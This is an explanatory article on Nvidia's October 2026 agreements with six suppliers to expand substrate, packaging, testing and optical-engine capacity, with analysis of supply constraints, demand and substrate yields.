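# Nvidia's October 2026 agreements with six suppliers to expand manufacturing capacity

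## The October 2026 announcement and the making of an AI accelerator

Nvidia is an American company that designs AI accelerators, which are processors built for the calculations of AI models. It sells them as packaged sets of chips, but it has no chip factories and pays other companies to make them. On 21 October 2026 it announced that it was working with six of these companies to expand production: Amkor, Ibiden, King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and Unimicron.

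The announcement covers four areas of manufacturing. Package substrates are the small layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the circuit board beneath it. Advanced packaging joins several chips into one closely wired unit. Testing sorts working chips from faulty ones. Optical engines are small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, so data can travel between machines through glass fibre.

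*英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, details what each company does. Yicai's shorter notice from the same day, *英伟达：与供应链伙伴扩大产能 加速AI基础设施建设* (2026), lists the same six companies and four areas.

| Company | Home country | Manufacturing step in the October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor | United States | Advanced packaging |
| Ibiden | Japan | Package substrates |
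| KYEC | Taiwan | Testing |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | Package substrates |
| SPIL | Taiwan | Optical engines |
| Unimicron | Taiwan | Package substrates |

Some of the suppliers are adding capacity outside their home countries. Amkor is American, but its part of the expansion is in South Korea, and KYEC is to set up a new test facility in the United States.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the agreements were needed because demand was enormous and capacity was the bottleneck, in a statement that 杨 reports in Chinese. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already indicated that supply could fall roughly $100 billion short of customer demand the following year. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that Huang said at GTC Berlin, an Nvidia conference,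 that the company would pay all three substrate makers in advance to help them expand.

杨 describes different arrangements for the six suppliers. The three substrate makers have agreements with Nvidia, and KYEC receives a prepayment (money that a customer pays before delivery, here to help a supplier build capacity). Amkor and SPIL have joint plans with Nvidia to expand, with targets and dates. Only Ibiden and KYEC have a dollar figure attached. The headline of *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) also refers to "billion-dollar deals with six major suppliers". "Billion-dollar" may be right for the package as a whole, but it is a stretch to apply it to each of the six.

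On 12 November 2026, before the plans were complete, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Colette Kress took over as interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, Kress presented the quarterly results as interim chief executive on 17 November, when the chair said the board had no intention of bringing Huang back.

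On 17 November Nvidia announced expanded commitments with six partners. Amkor, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and SPIL were also on the October list, but the November list had Foxconn, Kinsus and TSMC in place of Ibiden, KYEC and Unimicron. On 1 December Nvidia announced plans to expand production in the United States with a larger group of suppliers, including Amkor.

### A designer without factories

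The chip industry calls companies like Nvidia "fabless" because they don't have their own fabs, or chip factories. Nvidia's engineers decide what circuits a chip should contain and how to lay them out on the silicon, and other companies manufacture it. Debora Shoquist, who runs operations at Nvidia, says in NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), an interview on the company's blog, that the designers create a blueprint and the operations team has to find the people who can build it in volume.

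Nvidia (2026) counted hundreds of supply partners, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, when it announced in May that Vera Rubin, its current generation of AI systems, was moving into full production. The company, which relies on these partners' factories, had revenue of $115.84 billion in the quarter it reported in November, according to Wheatley, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres.

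The arrangement spares Nvidia the enormous cost of building and running chip plants, but it also means Nvidia cannot increase production by itself. If it wants a third more accelerators, a company in Japan has to be willing to build a substrate line, a company in Taiwan has to be willing to buy testers, and other suppliers have to expand too. Each has to believe that the orders will still be there when the new capacity is ready.

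Shoquist's interview helps explain why Nvidia would put its own money into other companies' factories. Shoquist says a supplier has to be highly technical, willing to do something new, and financially strong enough to invest in Nvidia's production increases. If a company meets only two of these requirements, Nvidia sometimes has to invest in it to make it a usable partner. This was less of an issue when Nvidia was a small chip company buying from a much larger industry and could pick the best technology on offer. Now it also buys in fields where suppliers are still small relative to its orders. Shoquist gives the example of optical component makers, which have the technology and the willingness but lack the scale or capital to build plants for the volume Nvidia needs.

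This is a company blog, and its tone is warm, as expected. For example, it describes a supplier who phones at 3 a.m. with a fix. But its remark about money is fairly frank and fits what Nvidia did in October.

### From wafer to rack

The easiest way to see what the six companies do is to follow one accelerator through production.

An AI accelerator begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. The wafers for Nvidia's leading products go to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). TSMC's machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, etch or deposit material along the pattern, and repeat this for each layer. After some months the wafer carries a grid of identical chips. Nvidia's accelerator chips are about as large as the machines can print in one piece,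 so a wafer holds only a few dozen. Nvidia said in November that the Vera Rubin systems use TSMC processes called 5nm and 3nm. These names once referred to a length in nanometres but now just label generations of the technology. None of the six October partners works at this stage.

The next step is wafer test. The manufacturing process is so fine that some chips on any wafer are defective. A machine lowers a set of tiny needles onto the contacts of each chip, sends signals through it and records whether the output is correct. Chips are tested now, rather than after the accelerator is complete, because later steps attach costly memory to them and one bad chip can ruin the whole assembly. KYEC, a testing specialist, works at this stage. Nvidia says KYEC and SPIL have worked on its chips for more than two decades.

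A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, and the good ones go on to advanced packaging. For an AI accelerator, this step joins several chips into one working device. For an ordinary chip, packaging is roughly what the word suggests, a box put around a finished product.

The main component to add is memory, which goes right beside the processor. An accelerator gets through data so quickly that it would sit idle much of the time if the data had to come from memory chips elsewhere on a circuit board. It uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and connected vertically through the stack. SK Hynix, Samsung Electronics and Micron make HBM. A photograph in Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026) shows an Nvidia GB300 "superchip" carrying SK Hynix's HBM, which SK Hynix displayed at the Computex trade fair in Taipei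 in June 2026.

Each stack of the newest generation of HBM has 2,048 data lines to the processor, and an accelerator has several stacks. No circuit board can hold wires fine enough and close enough together for all these lines, so the processor and memory sit on an interposer, a thin piece with very fine wiring that connects the chips. TSMC's family of methods for doing this is called CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, after the order of the steps. The packaging plant places processors and memory stacks on a wafer that holds many interposers side by side, which is separate from the wafer the processors came from. It then cuts this wafer into units and mounts each unit on a substrate.

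Amkor, which packages and tests chips for other companies, plans with Nvidia to expand capacity for interposer wafers, 杨 reports. The two companies had already agreed in July to develop packaging and test technologies together, and Nvidia had made a prepayment towards more capacity in the United States, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*.

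Three of the six October partners, Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, make substrates in separate factories and ship them to the packaging plant. The contacts on the underside of an interposer are a fraction of a millimetre apart, much too close for a circuit board, so the substrate spreads them out layer by layer until the spacing suits the board. It also carries power up to the chips. In high-end substrates, the layers are made of an insulating film called ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film), with copper wiring between them.

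Larger accelerators need larger substrates, which are hard to make well. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026), which draws on a Samsung Electro-Mechanics press release, explains that warping and flatness determine how many usable units a factory gets and how long they last. Manufacturers attach the substrate to a unit that already contains finished processors and memory, so a bad substrate can waste parts worth far more than the substrate itself.

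杨 describes Samsung Electro-Mechanics as a new member of Nvidia's substrate supply chain, whereas Nvidia's ties with Unimicron are older. Evertiq says that the Samsung Electro-Mechanics agreement covers substrates for accelerators and also for the network switches that connect chips inside data centres.

The accelerator, now complete as a component, goes through final test. Testers run the whole package, including the memory, at roughly its working speed and temperature, because a chip that passed on the wafer may have been damaged since, or one of the thousands of new connections may have failed. KYEC also does final testing. 杨 gives a single target for all of Nvidia's semiconductor testing, so it is not clear how much of the new capacity will go to wafers and how much to finished packages.

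The next steps are more like ordinary electronics manufacturing. A manufacturer solders the accelerator to a circuit board with other components, such as the general-purpose processors that manage its work. It then fits the boards into trays and the trays into a rack, a cabinet about the height of a person. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, which work together almost as a single machine. Foxconn and Wistron are among the companies that do this assembly. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA Unveils Plans to Ramp Up American Manufacturing of AI Supercomputers* describes a plan for Foxconn to build Nvidia's systems in Houston and Wistron to build them in Dallas. None of the six suppliers in the October agreements is involved at this stage either.

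SPIL's part of the October announcement concerns the network rather than the accelerator. A large AI system consists of many racks, and network switches pass data between them. Electrical signals in copper wire fade over distance, so the longer links use light in glass fibre. In most equipment, plug-in modules at the edge of the switch convert between electrical signals and light. Co-packaged optics instead places optical engines, which do this conversion, in the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path and saves power. SPIL is to make more of these engines in Taiwan.

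DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA擴大台美韓夥伴合作承諾 獲點名供應鏈一覽* (2026) mentions that SPIL belongs to ASE Technology Holding, a Taiwanese packaging and testing group. SPIL is best known for packaging chips, so building optical engines is a slightly odd role for it, but both jobs largely involve joining small parts very precisely. Shoquist says in Nvidia's interview that co-packaged optics requires entirely new supply chains, with large partners that are new to optics. SPIL also still packages chips for Nvidia, and the November release, unlike the October announcement, lists it under advanced packaging.

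The October list does not include TSMC, which makes the processors and has its own packaging lines, or the companies that make HBM. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is an affiliate of the memory maker Samsung Electronics, but it is a separate company and does not make memory chips. Nvidia may still have arrangements with the missing suppliers. TSMC is one of the six companies in the 17 November release, and Nvidia included both TSMC and Micron among its partners on 1 December. But the October agreements alone do not increase production of processor wafers or HBM stacks. "We need wafers like we need air," Shoquist said, starting with the most critical components when asked how Nvidia sets priorities across its suppliers.

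## Why supply limits how much Nvidia can sell

On 26 August 2026, eight weeks before the October announcement, Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, which runs from early 2027 to January 2028. She called this "a supply-constrained outlook", meaning that Nvidia thought its suppliers could support 70% growth but customers wanted more. When an analyst asked what the number would be without the constraint, Huang said it would be "a lot higher".

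Nvidia had never before forecast a whole year ahead. According to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), analysts had been expecting growth of about 44%. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

### How large the shortfall is

Martin inferred the figure of roughly $100 billion for unmet demand from the call; Nvidia did not publish it. Analysts on average expected Nvidia's revenue to be $411 billion in fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. Growth of 70% would bring that to about $699 billion. But Kress also said that customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year", which Martin reads as revenue doubling to $822 billion, or $123 billion more than 70% growth would bring.

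Kress's phrase could mean a doubling of growth or a doubling of revenue. But three analysts on the call described it to Huang as 100% growth in demand and he did not correct them, so Martin's reading is probably right.

In November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. This was above the top of the range it had forecast in August, $108 billion plus or minus 2%. Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion of the total (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, compared with the $125 billion that analysts expected (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75%.

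That 75% applies to a larger starting figure of about $424 billion, the sum of the year's three reported quarters and the forecast for the fourth.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue, fiscal 2027 | $411 billion | $424 billion |
| Nvidia's growth forecast for fiscal 2028 | 70% | 75% |
| Revenue this implies for fiscal 2028 | $699 billion | $742 billion |
| Revenue if it doubled | $822 billion | $848 billion |
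| Shortfall | $123 billion | $106 billion |

The November column is based on the assumption that customers still wanted twice as much as the year before. Kress repeated the 75% forecast at a UBS conference on 1 December and said demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Kress had been interim chief executive until the board reinstated Huang on 22 November.

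These dollar figures overstate how much more the factories have to make, because Nvidia is also raising its prices. The increases are due at the start of fiscal 2028, and Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial, whom Gerut quotes, put them at about 15%. If that applied to everything Nvidia sells, 70% more revenue would require only about 48% more product. On the August call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked how much of the growth came from pricing, but Huang did not address pricing in his answer.

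Huang said that Nvidia takes in about $40 billion from a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power with Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion with the previous generation. Some of that increase, but not all, pays for extra parts that suppliers have to make.

### Which parts are short

Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the worst constraints, and suggested data-centre power, memory and wafers as candidates. Huang declined to rank them, saying, "Our entire supply chain is challenged." He had avoided a similar question in November 2025 by saying that power, financing, memory and foundry capacity were all constraints, according to a summary of that call by VectorShift, an AI software company. Buyers have a commercial reason to be vague, because naming their scarcest part invites its maker to charge more.

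The evidence is clearest for memory, which Martin calls the biggest supply constraint that Nvidia cited. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would keep rising the following year. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75% in the quarter to July, and Kress expected it to fall to 71% or 72% by the quarter ending in January. Kress also admitted that the AI buildout was causing much of the scarcity, so Nvidia is partly responsible for the shortage.

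Nvidia responded by buying memory years ahead. Its supply commitments rose by $160 billion in the quarter to July, "primarily for memory procurement", according to a statement by Kress quoted by Jon Peddie Research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that the memory purchases are worth up to $160 billion and include a supply pact with SK Hynix. But $160 billion is the entire increase, so if memory was only the main part of it, the memory purchases must be worth less. It's also unclear how much of the memory is high-bandwidth, because Nvidia's systems use ordinary memory chips too.

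A promise to buy memory gives Nvidia a larger claim on what the makers can produce and gives them a reason to expand production, though it doesn't itself increase supply. Kress said Nvidia was working with all three big memory makers to increase capacity, but gave no volumes or dates for the new production.

The shortage of TSMC's wafers and CoWoS packaging is harder to gauge. In November 2025 Nvidia named CoWoS and energy as the main limits on its growth, according to a summary on the investing site Longport. Nobody from Nvidia mentioned CoWoS on the August 2026 call. TSMC may have caught up with demand, or memory may just have become the more serious problem. Huang told reporters in June that Nvidia had raised its capacity "by 2x" for the second half of 2026, the Taipei Times reported, which would have required many more wafers and much more packaging. But Shoquist still put wafers first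 among the components that Nvidia chases. Nvidia also included TSMC in its expanded commitments of 17 November, so it evidently wants more from TSMC than it has.

The October agreements add neither memory nor processor wafers, though Amkor's interposer wafers should relieve part of the packaging step.

Data centre construction also limits Nvidia's sales, because customers will not want accelerators until they have somewhere to install them. The shortages extend to the companies that supply data centres under construction, according to Manufacturing Dive. Huang said customers often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years in advance.

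### The scarcest part sets the output

A finished system needs every one of its parts, so the part in shortest supply decides how many systems come out:

**output = the minimum, over all steps, of (capacity × yield ÷ units needed per system)**

Capacity is the number of units a step can produce in a given period, and yield is the share of those units that work. Multiplying capacity by yield, then dividing by the number of units in each system, gives the number of systems each step could support, so the steps can be compared.

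Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. Suppose a system needs two processors, eight memory stacks and one substrate.

| Part | Capacity per month | Yield | Needed per system | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, from wafers | 250 | 80% | 2 | 100 systems |
| Memory stacks | 800 | 80% | 8 | 80 systems |
| Substrates | 100 | 90% | 1 | 90 systems |

Nvidia could sell 80 systems a month. Suppose it pays the substrate maker to expand from 100 units to 250. At the same yield, there would be enough substrates for 225 systems, but Nvidia would still sell only 80, leaving unused substrates for another 145.

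The new substrate line becomes useful once memory supply grows. Suppose the memory makers expand a year later, so that there is enough memory for 120 systems a month. Without the new substrate line, output would stop at 90. With it, output would reach 100, where wafers become the limit. Ten more systems a month is a small gain for a substrate expansion of 150%, and it depends on the memory makers expanding too. The October agreements are in roughly the same position. They can stop substrates, packaging and testing from becoming the next bottleneck, but they can't fix the memory shortage.

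Yield matters as much as new factories do. If the memory makers in the example raised their yield from 80% to 90%, they would make enough memory for 90 systems without adding any machines. Huang told analysts in August that he expected higher yields and new capacity arriving "every day" to help narrow the gap.

The formula leaves out stocks of parts, which can cover a shortage for a while, and Nvidia's ability to shift scarce memory to the products that earn the most from it. It also leaves out how the steps affect one another. For example, a bad substrate discovered late wastes the good memory packaged with it. But over a year or more, the scarcest part usually limits how much Nvidia can sell.

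If customers wanted twice as much as the year before and Nvidia could supply 1.75 times as much, Nvidia would need about 14% more output to meet demand. Every production step without spare capacity would have to raise its output by that much.

### Whether demand really exceeds supply

So far the evidence for excess demand comes mostly from Nvidia, which has good reasons to claim it. Investors would much rather hear that a company's sales are limited by supply than by demand. Nvidia also needs to convince suppliers who are deciding whether to build factories. Huang said he wanted customers, shareholders and the supply chain to see "the same view" because everyone was committing so many resources, and that he would need the whole supply chain's help.

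Customers' forecasts don't commit them to buy, either. When waits are long, buyers tend to ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough, and some of that demand disappears when the shortage ends.

Nvidia does have firm orders, though. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is to install 2 million more of Nvidia's accelerators between the autumn of 2026 and the middle of 2028. Kress said every major hyperscaler (the largest cloud companies) had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin. In November she said the biggest customers had asked just the week before how they could get more supply, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达：上调2028年营收增长预期至75%* (2026).

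The cloud companies' budgets are a rough check on the claim that demand will double. Kress said the five largest were expected to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. Hyperscalers account for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Huang said the rest of the business was growing by 100% a year. If Nvidia kept the same share of the cloud companies' spending and the rest kept doubling, demand would grow by about 80%. That is slightly more than the 75% Nvidia says it can supply, but well short of 100%. The budgets may understate what the cloud companies want, since they have no reason to budget for accelerators that nobody can deliver. Still, this estimate is a reason to treat $100 billion as the high end.

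Martin's interviews with several companies that install Nvidia's systems point to a real shortage. One director at a large installer said that business customers might wait eight to 12 months for their equipment. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts called demand "nonstop", even without financial assistance to buyers. Both sell Nvidia's products and are not neutral, but they lose sales when waits are long. Waits also vary by manufacturer, according to Rudometkin. Some quoted him 12 to 16 weeks for a system, while Supermicro, which had built up stock at its own risk, could ship certain models in about two.

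Prices are better evidence of demand than forecasts, which are easier to exaggerate. Memory makers have raised prices sharply and still sell what they make, which is hard to explain without strong demand, though some of it may come from buyers other than Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's own price increase, which takes effect only in early 2027, will be a better test. Birmingham thinks it is dangerous to charge more while customers don't yet know what return they will get on AI. If they pay the higher prices and keep ordering, that will be stronger evidence of demand than statements by Kress or Huang on a call.

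The biggest reason to doubt that supply limits Nvidia's sales is that Nvidia is helping some customers to pay. It has invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs. Gerut reports that it has also given guarantees of up to $108.5 billion, mostly for a site in Ohio where OpenAI will use Nvidia's systems. For neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a new data centre's capacity so that banks will lend the money to build it. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the revenue above this guaranteed minimum. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, since the money Nvidia puts in can come back to it as sales.

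The venture investor Tunguz (2026) adds that Nvidia's customers were taking 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion. He sees this as another way of funding buyers. Kress attributed the slower payment to longer terms that Nvidia had given certain customers with strong credit for large orders delivered over several quarters. If so, it is little evidence that sales depend on financially weak customers.

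Kress said that the AI labs Nvidia expects to back with its own finances would make up roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. On the August figures, a quarter of $699 billion is about $175 billion, which is more than the $123 billion shortfall. Without any of those purchases, demand would be about $647 billion, and Nvidia would have more parts than it needed and miss its forecast.

That is an extreme case. The labs have paying users and would surely buy a good deal without Nvidia's help, and Kress said that one of them had already secured substantial capacity on its own credit. Even so, Nvidia seems to have been short of parts in 2026. It is much less certain that the shortage will last throughout fiscal 2028, when the new factories are supposed to be filling up.

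Investors have noticed the risk. In July there were reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI's capacity in Ohio. The yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default for five years then roughly doubled, though it is still low. It rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the sum insured, according to Birmingham.

Kress argues that Nvidia's risk is limited because other customers could use the same equipment if a lab failed to pay. This is true as long as other customers are waiting for it. If a large lab ran out of money because the whole AI business had slowed down, there would probably be no customers waiting.

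## Package substrates: Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron

Three of the six October suppliers, Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron, make package substrates. Their part of the plan has the longest timetable, running to late 2029. Nvidia's October release, which Targeted News Service reprinted, opens with their agreements.

A finished substrate looks like a small, plain circuit board, but it takes weeks to make. Because of the way substrates are made, a factory can run out of capacity even when the number of chips it serves has barely grown.

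### How a factory makes a substrate

A substrate starts with its core, a stiff sheet of glass cloth soaked in resin, with copper foil on both faces. The factory works on large panels, about half a metre on each side, and cuts them into separate substrates at the end. It drills holes through the core and plates them with copper so that current can pass between the faces. It then plugs the holes with resin and etches the foil on each face into a first pattern of wiring.

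The next layer is the ABF. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for the seasoning MSG, developed this film in the 1990s and still makes nearly all of the world's supply. The film arrives on rolls, and a vacuum press lays it on both faces of the panel and warms it so that the resin softens and flows into the gaps between the copper lines. An oven then hardens the resin into a smooth insulating layer a few hundredths of a millimetre thick.

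A laser drills holes through the film to the copper underneath. Each hole is roughly a twentieth of a millimetre wide, and a large substrate needs many thousands of them. The laser leaves a smear of resin at the bottom of each hole. This resin would block the current, so a chemical bath removes it. The bath also roughens the film, which helps the next layer of copper stick.

To make the wiring, the factory coats the whole surface with a very thin layer of copper and covers that with a light-sensitive film. It projects the wiring pattern onto the film and washes the film away wherever a copper line should go. An electric current then deposits copper in these channels and in the laser-drilled holes. Finally, the factory strips off the remaining film and etches away the thin copper layer between the lines. This method allows finer wiring than etching lines out of thick foil, because the etching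 liquid also eats into the sides of the lines.

That completes one layer on each face. The panel goes back to the vacuum press for more ABF, then to the laser and the copper baths, and repeats this cycle until it has all its layers. A substrate with 20 of these layers, ten on each face, goes through the machines ten times.

After the last layer, the factory adds a protective coating with openings for the contacts, puts solder on the contacts, cuts up the panel and tests each substrate electrically. Cameras also inspect the wiring after each layer, while it is still visible. The factory can't remove a bad substrate from the middle of a panel, so it marks the bad one and keeps adding layers to it along with its neighbours, which limits the savings from finding defects early.

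### Why larger packages use so much capacity

A substrate works only if all its layers work. If each layer has a 99% chance of being good, and faults in different layers are unrelated, the share of good substrates after 20 layers is:

**0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%**

So a factory that gets 99 layers in 100 right still throws away nearly a fifth of what it makes. Small differences in the success rate matter a great deal:

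| Chance that a layer is good | Good substrates with 10 layers | Good substrates with 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% |

Substrate makers guard their real yields closely, so these figures are only illustrative. But a factory that improves its yield from 99% to 99.5% per layer gets about 11% more good 20-layer substrates from the same building and machines.

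Larger substrates add to the problem because fewer fit on a panel and each has more area where dust can land. This example compares a 50-millimetre substrate with 10 layers and a 100-millimetre substrate with 20, each made on a panel with a usable area of 500 by 500 millimetres. It ignores the gaps between substrates and assumes that faults rise in proportion to area.

| | 50 mm, 10 layers | 100 mm, 20 layers |
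|---|---|---|
| Substrates on a panel | 100 | 25 |
| Chance that a layer is good | 99% | 96% |
| Yield | 90% | 45% |
| Good substrates from a panel | 90 | 11 |
| Passes through the machines | 5 | 10 |
| Good substrates per pass | 18 | 1.1 |

The larger substrate takes about 16 times as much of the factory's time. It can also carry more chips, but even with four times as many processors, each one would need four times as much substrate capacity as before.

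The example probably exaggerates, because a manufacturer would work hard to raise a yield as bad as 45%. Even with a perfect yield, though, the larger substrate would take eight times as much machine time, or twice as much per processor. Counting chips therefore underestimates how many substrate factories the industry needs. In *The ABF substrate data center roadmap*, Uko (2026) names both the growing size of accelerator packages and soaring demand as causes of the bottlenecks that substrate makers are trying to clear.

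### The target of 2.5 times

Nvidia wants the substrate capacity for its products to reach 2.5 times its current level within three years. In November, Nvidia described this as "an aggregate 2.5x increase", which could also mean an increase to 3.5 times the current level. The intended total is almost certainly 2.5 times, since EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026) and 杨's Chinese account of the October release both give that figure as the total.

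The growth rate that takes capacity to 2.5 times in three years is the cube root of 2.5, minus one:

**2.5^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.36, or about 36% a year**

If capacity is 100 now, steady growth would bring it to 136 after one year, 184 after two and 250 after three.

That is fast for heavy manufacturing but slower than Nvidia plans to grow. To reach its forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 with prices 15% higher, the company would have to deliver about 52% more product. Substrate capacity that grew by 36% would not keep up for long unless the factories started with spare capacity.

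Nvidia hasn't explained how it measures capacity, which affects how many accelerators the target would support. Substrate makers usually count panels or area. If Nvidia does the same, and each accelerator in 2029 takes 1.5 times as much substrate capacity as one does now, then 2.5 times the capacity would be enough for only 1.67 times as many accelerators, or growth of about 19% a year. But each of those accelerators would presumably do much more computing and sell for more, so Nvidia's revenue could grow much faster than its unit sales.

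The target covers substrates for Nvidia, not the three suppliers' total output, so the suppliers could reach part of it by giving Nvidia a larger share of their existing lines. The agreements seem to include some such reallocation, most clearly at Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

### Ibiden's Ono plant

Ibiden began in 1912 as a hydroelectric power company in Gifu, in central Japan, and is now one of the leading makers of substrates for high-end processors. Its agreement with Nvidia has the largest stated sum of the three. Nvidia is prepaying billions of dollars to reserve capacity at Ibiden's Ono plant, according to 杨. Ibiden is to triple the plant's capacity, and the new capacity should start to ramp up in the first quarter of 2028.

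Neither company has given the exact amount or a date for full production. In NVIDIA's November release, Ibiden's chief executive, Koji Kawashima, confirmed that the company was expanding Ono to meet growing demand but gave no figures.

A new line can take a long time to reach full output because it has to produce trial panels, engineers have to find the causes of faults, and the customer has to approve the results. By the arithmetic above, a line that started at 98% per layer would lose a third of its 20-layer substrates, and would lose less than a fifth once it reached 99%. Ono's new machines will probably contribute little in the first few months of 2028.

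Tripling output at Ono would not triple Ibiden's total substrate output, because Ibiden has other substrate plants. Nvidia's target requires 150% more substrates than it gets now. Tripling Ono's output would add twice what the plant makes today, so it would supply the whole increase only if Ono already made 75% of Nvidia's current supply and sent all its new output to Nvidia.

Ibiden has announced other spending that is easy to confuse with its Nvidia agreement. It announced a ¥151 billion investment in October, and in November it approved another ¥171.5 billion, aimed at fiscal 2030. Each is worth about a billion dollars. Reports also describe a ¥2 trillion plan for a site, more than ten times as large as either investment.

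The yen figures are what Ibiden plans to spend, and none of these figures is the size of Nvidia's prepayment. Adding them to the prepayment would be a mistake, because Ibiden could use Nvidia's money for part of its planned spending. A prepayment of even $2 billion would be larger than either the October or the November investment.

The dates also differ, because a Japanese company's fiscal 2030 normally starts in April 2030, while Nvidia's ends in January 2030. The November investment therefore targets a period after October 2029, when Nvidia's three-year target falls. It is better evidence that Ibiden expects substrate demand to last than that Nvidia will reach its target. The ¥2 trillion plan is even further from usable capacity, since the evidence for it comes from reports.

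### Samsung Electro-Mechanics, the new supplier

Samsung Electro-Mechanics is the only one of the three that can help Nvidia almost at once. It is to provide what 杨 describes as immediate capacity from its existing lines in South Korea. The multiyear agreement begins in 2026, according to *Nvidia broadens ties with Korean component makers* (Lee, 2026).

In the longer term, the companies plan to upgrade the factories in Sejong and Busan and build new ones there. Evertiq describes this plan as a joint investment in production lines dedicated to Nvidia.

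Samsung Electro-Mechanics expects its shipments under the agreement to grow by a double-digit percentage each year for several years, EconoTimes reports. The company also expects Nvidia's allocation to take up a "significant share" of its yearly substrate production by 2028. Neither forecast includes an exact figure.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics plans full-scale mass production at the expanded Sejong and Busan sites from 2029, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전기·엔비디아, GPU용 기판 협력 확대…추가 자금 지원 검토*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Nvidia's significant share in 2028 therefore has to come mostly from existing lines, plus whatever the new ones make as they ramp up. Those existing lines are unlikely to have been idle in such a tight market, so some of Nvidia's gain in the early years is probably production that other customers would otherwise have bought.

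The cost of the Korean expansion is unclear. EconoTimes' *Samsung and NVIDIA Expand South Korean Substrate Output for AI Chips* (2026) mentions a reported investment of 3.7 trillion won ($2.8 billion) and some role for the carmaker Tesla, but the companies have confirmed neither. *Semiconductors Stack* (2026), an industry overview by the newsletter Second Order by TKN, also treats the funding by Nvidia and Tesla as reported rather than established. If Tesla is paying for some of the lines, it presumably wants substrates in return, so not all of the expansion would be for Nvidia.

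On 19 October, two days before Nvidia's announcement, Samsung Electro-Mechanics disclosed a smaller, unrelated order worth 360.5 billion won ($271 million). The order is for substrates that go under memory chips, according to Jo (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics wins W360.5b memory substrate supply deal*.

Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics amended their agreement on 17 November, less than a month after announcing it. Nvidia described the amendment as a way to "improve operational capabilities at existing factories" so that they can support higher production. The next day, Samsung Electro-Mechanics spoke instead of supplying more substrates for Nvidia's next generation of processors, and of further funding that Nvidia might provide for Sejong and Busan, according to Nam (2026) in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia*.

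These accounts are compatible. The improvements to existing factories are agreed, but Nvidia is still considering the extra money, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics Adds MLCCs to Nvidia's AI Partnership* (2026) reports that the company disclosed no amount. 권 writes that the extra money would add to the large-scale funding agreed in October and pay for buildings and advanced manufacturing equipment. Samsung Electro-Mechanics also wants to run its existing lines more efficiently and tighten its quality control.

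The part of the amendment that covers better operation of existing lines may matter more to Nvidia in 2027 than the new factories at Sejong and Busan, which are years from full production. Raising the yield on a running line produces more substrates within months, and the 11% gain in the earlier example needed an improvement of only half a percentage point per layer.

The amendment also covers multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs), tiny stacks of ceramic and metal layers that store electric charge and release it when needed. An accelerator's demand for current jumps when its circuits all start work together, and without capacitors close by, the voltage would dip and cause errors. MLCC supply is tight too. Samsung Electro-Mechanics raised its MLCC prices by 30% in August, according to Custer Consulting's *The New Substrate*, which describes capacity as fully committed.

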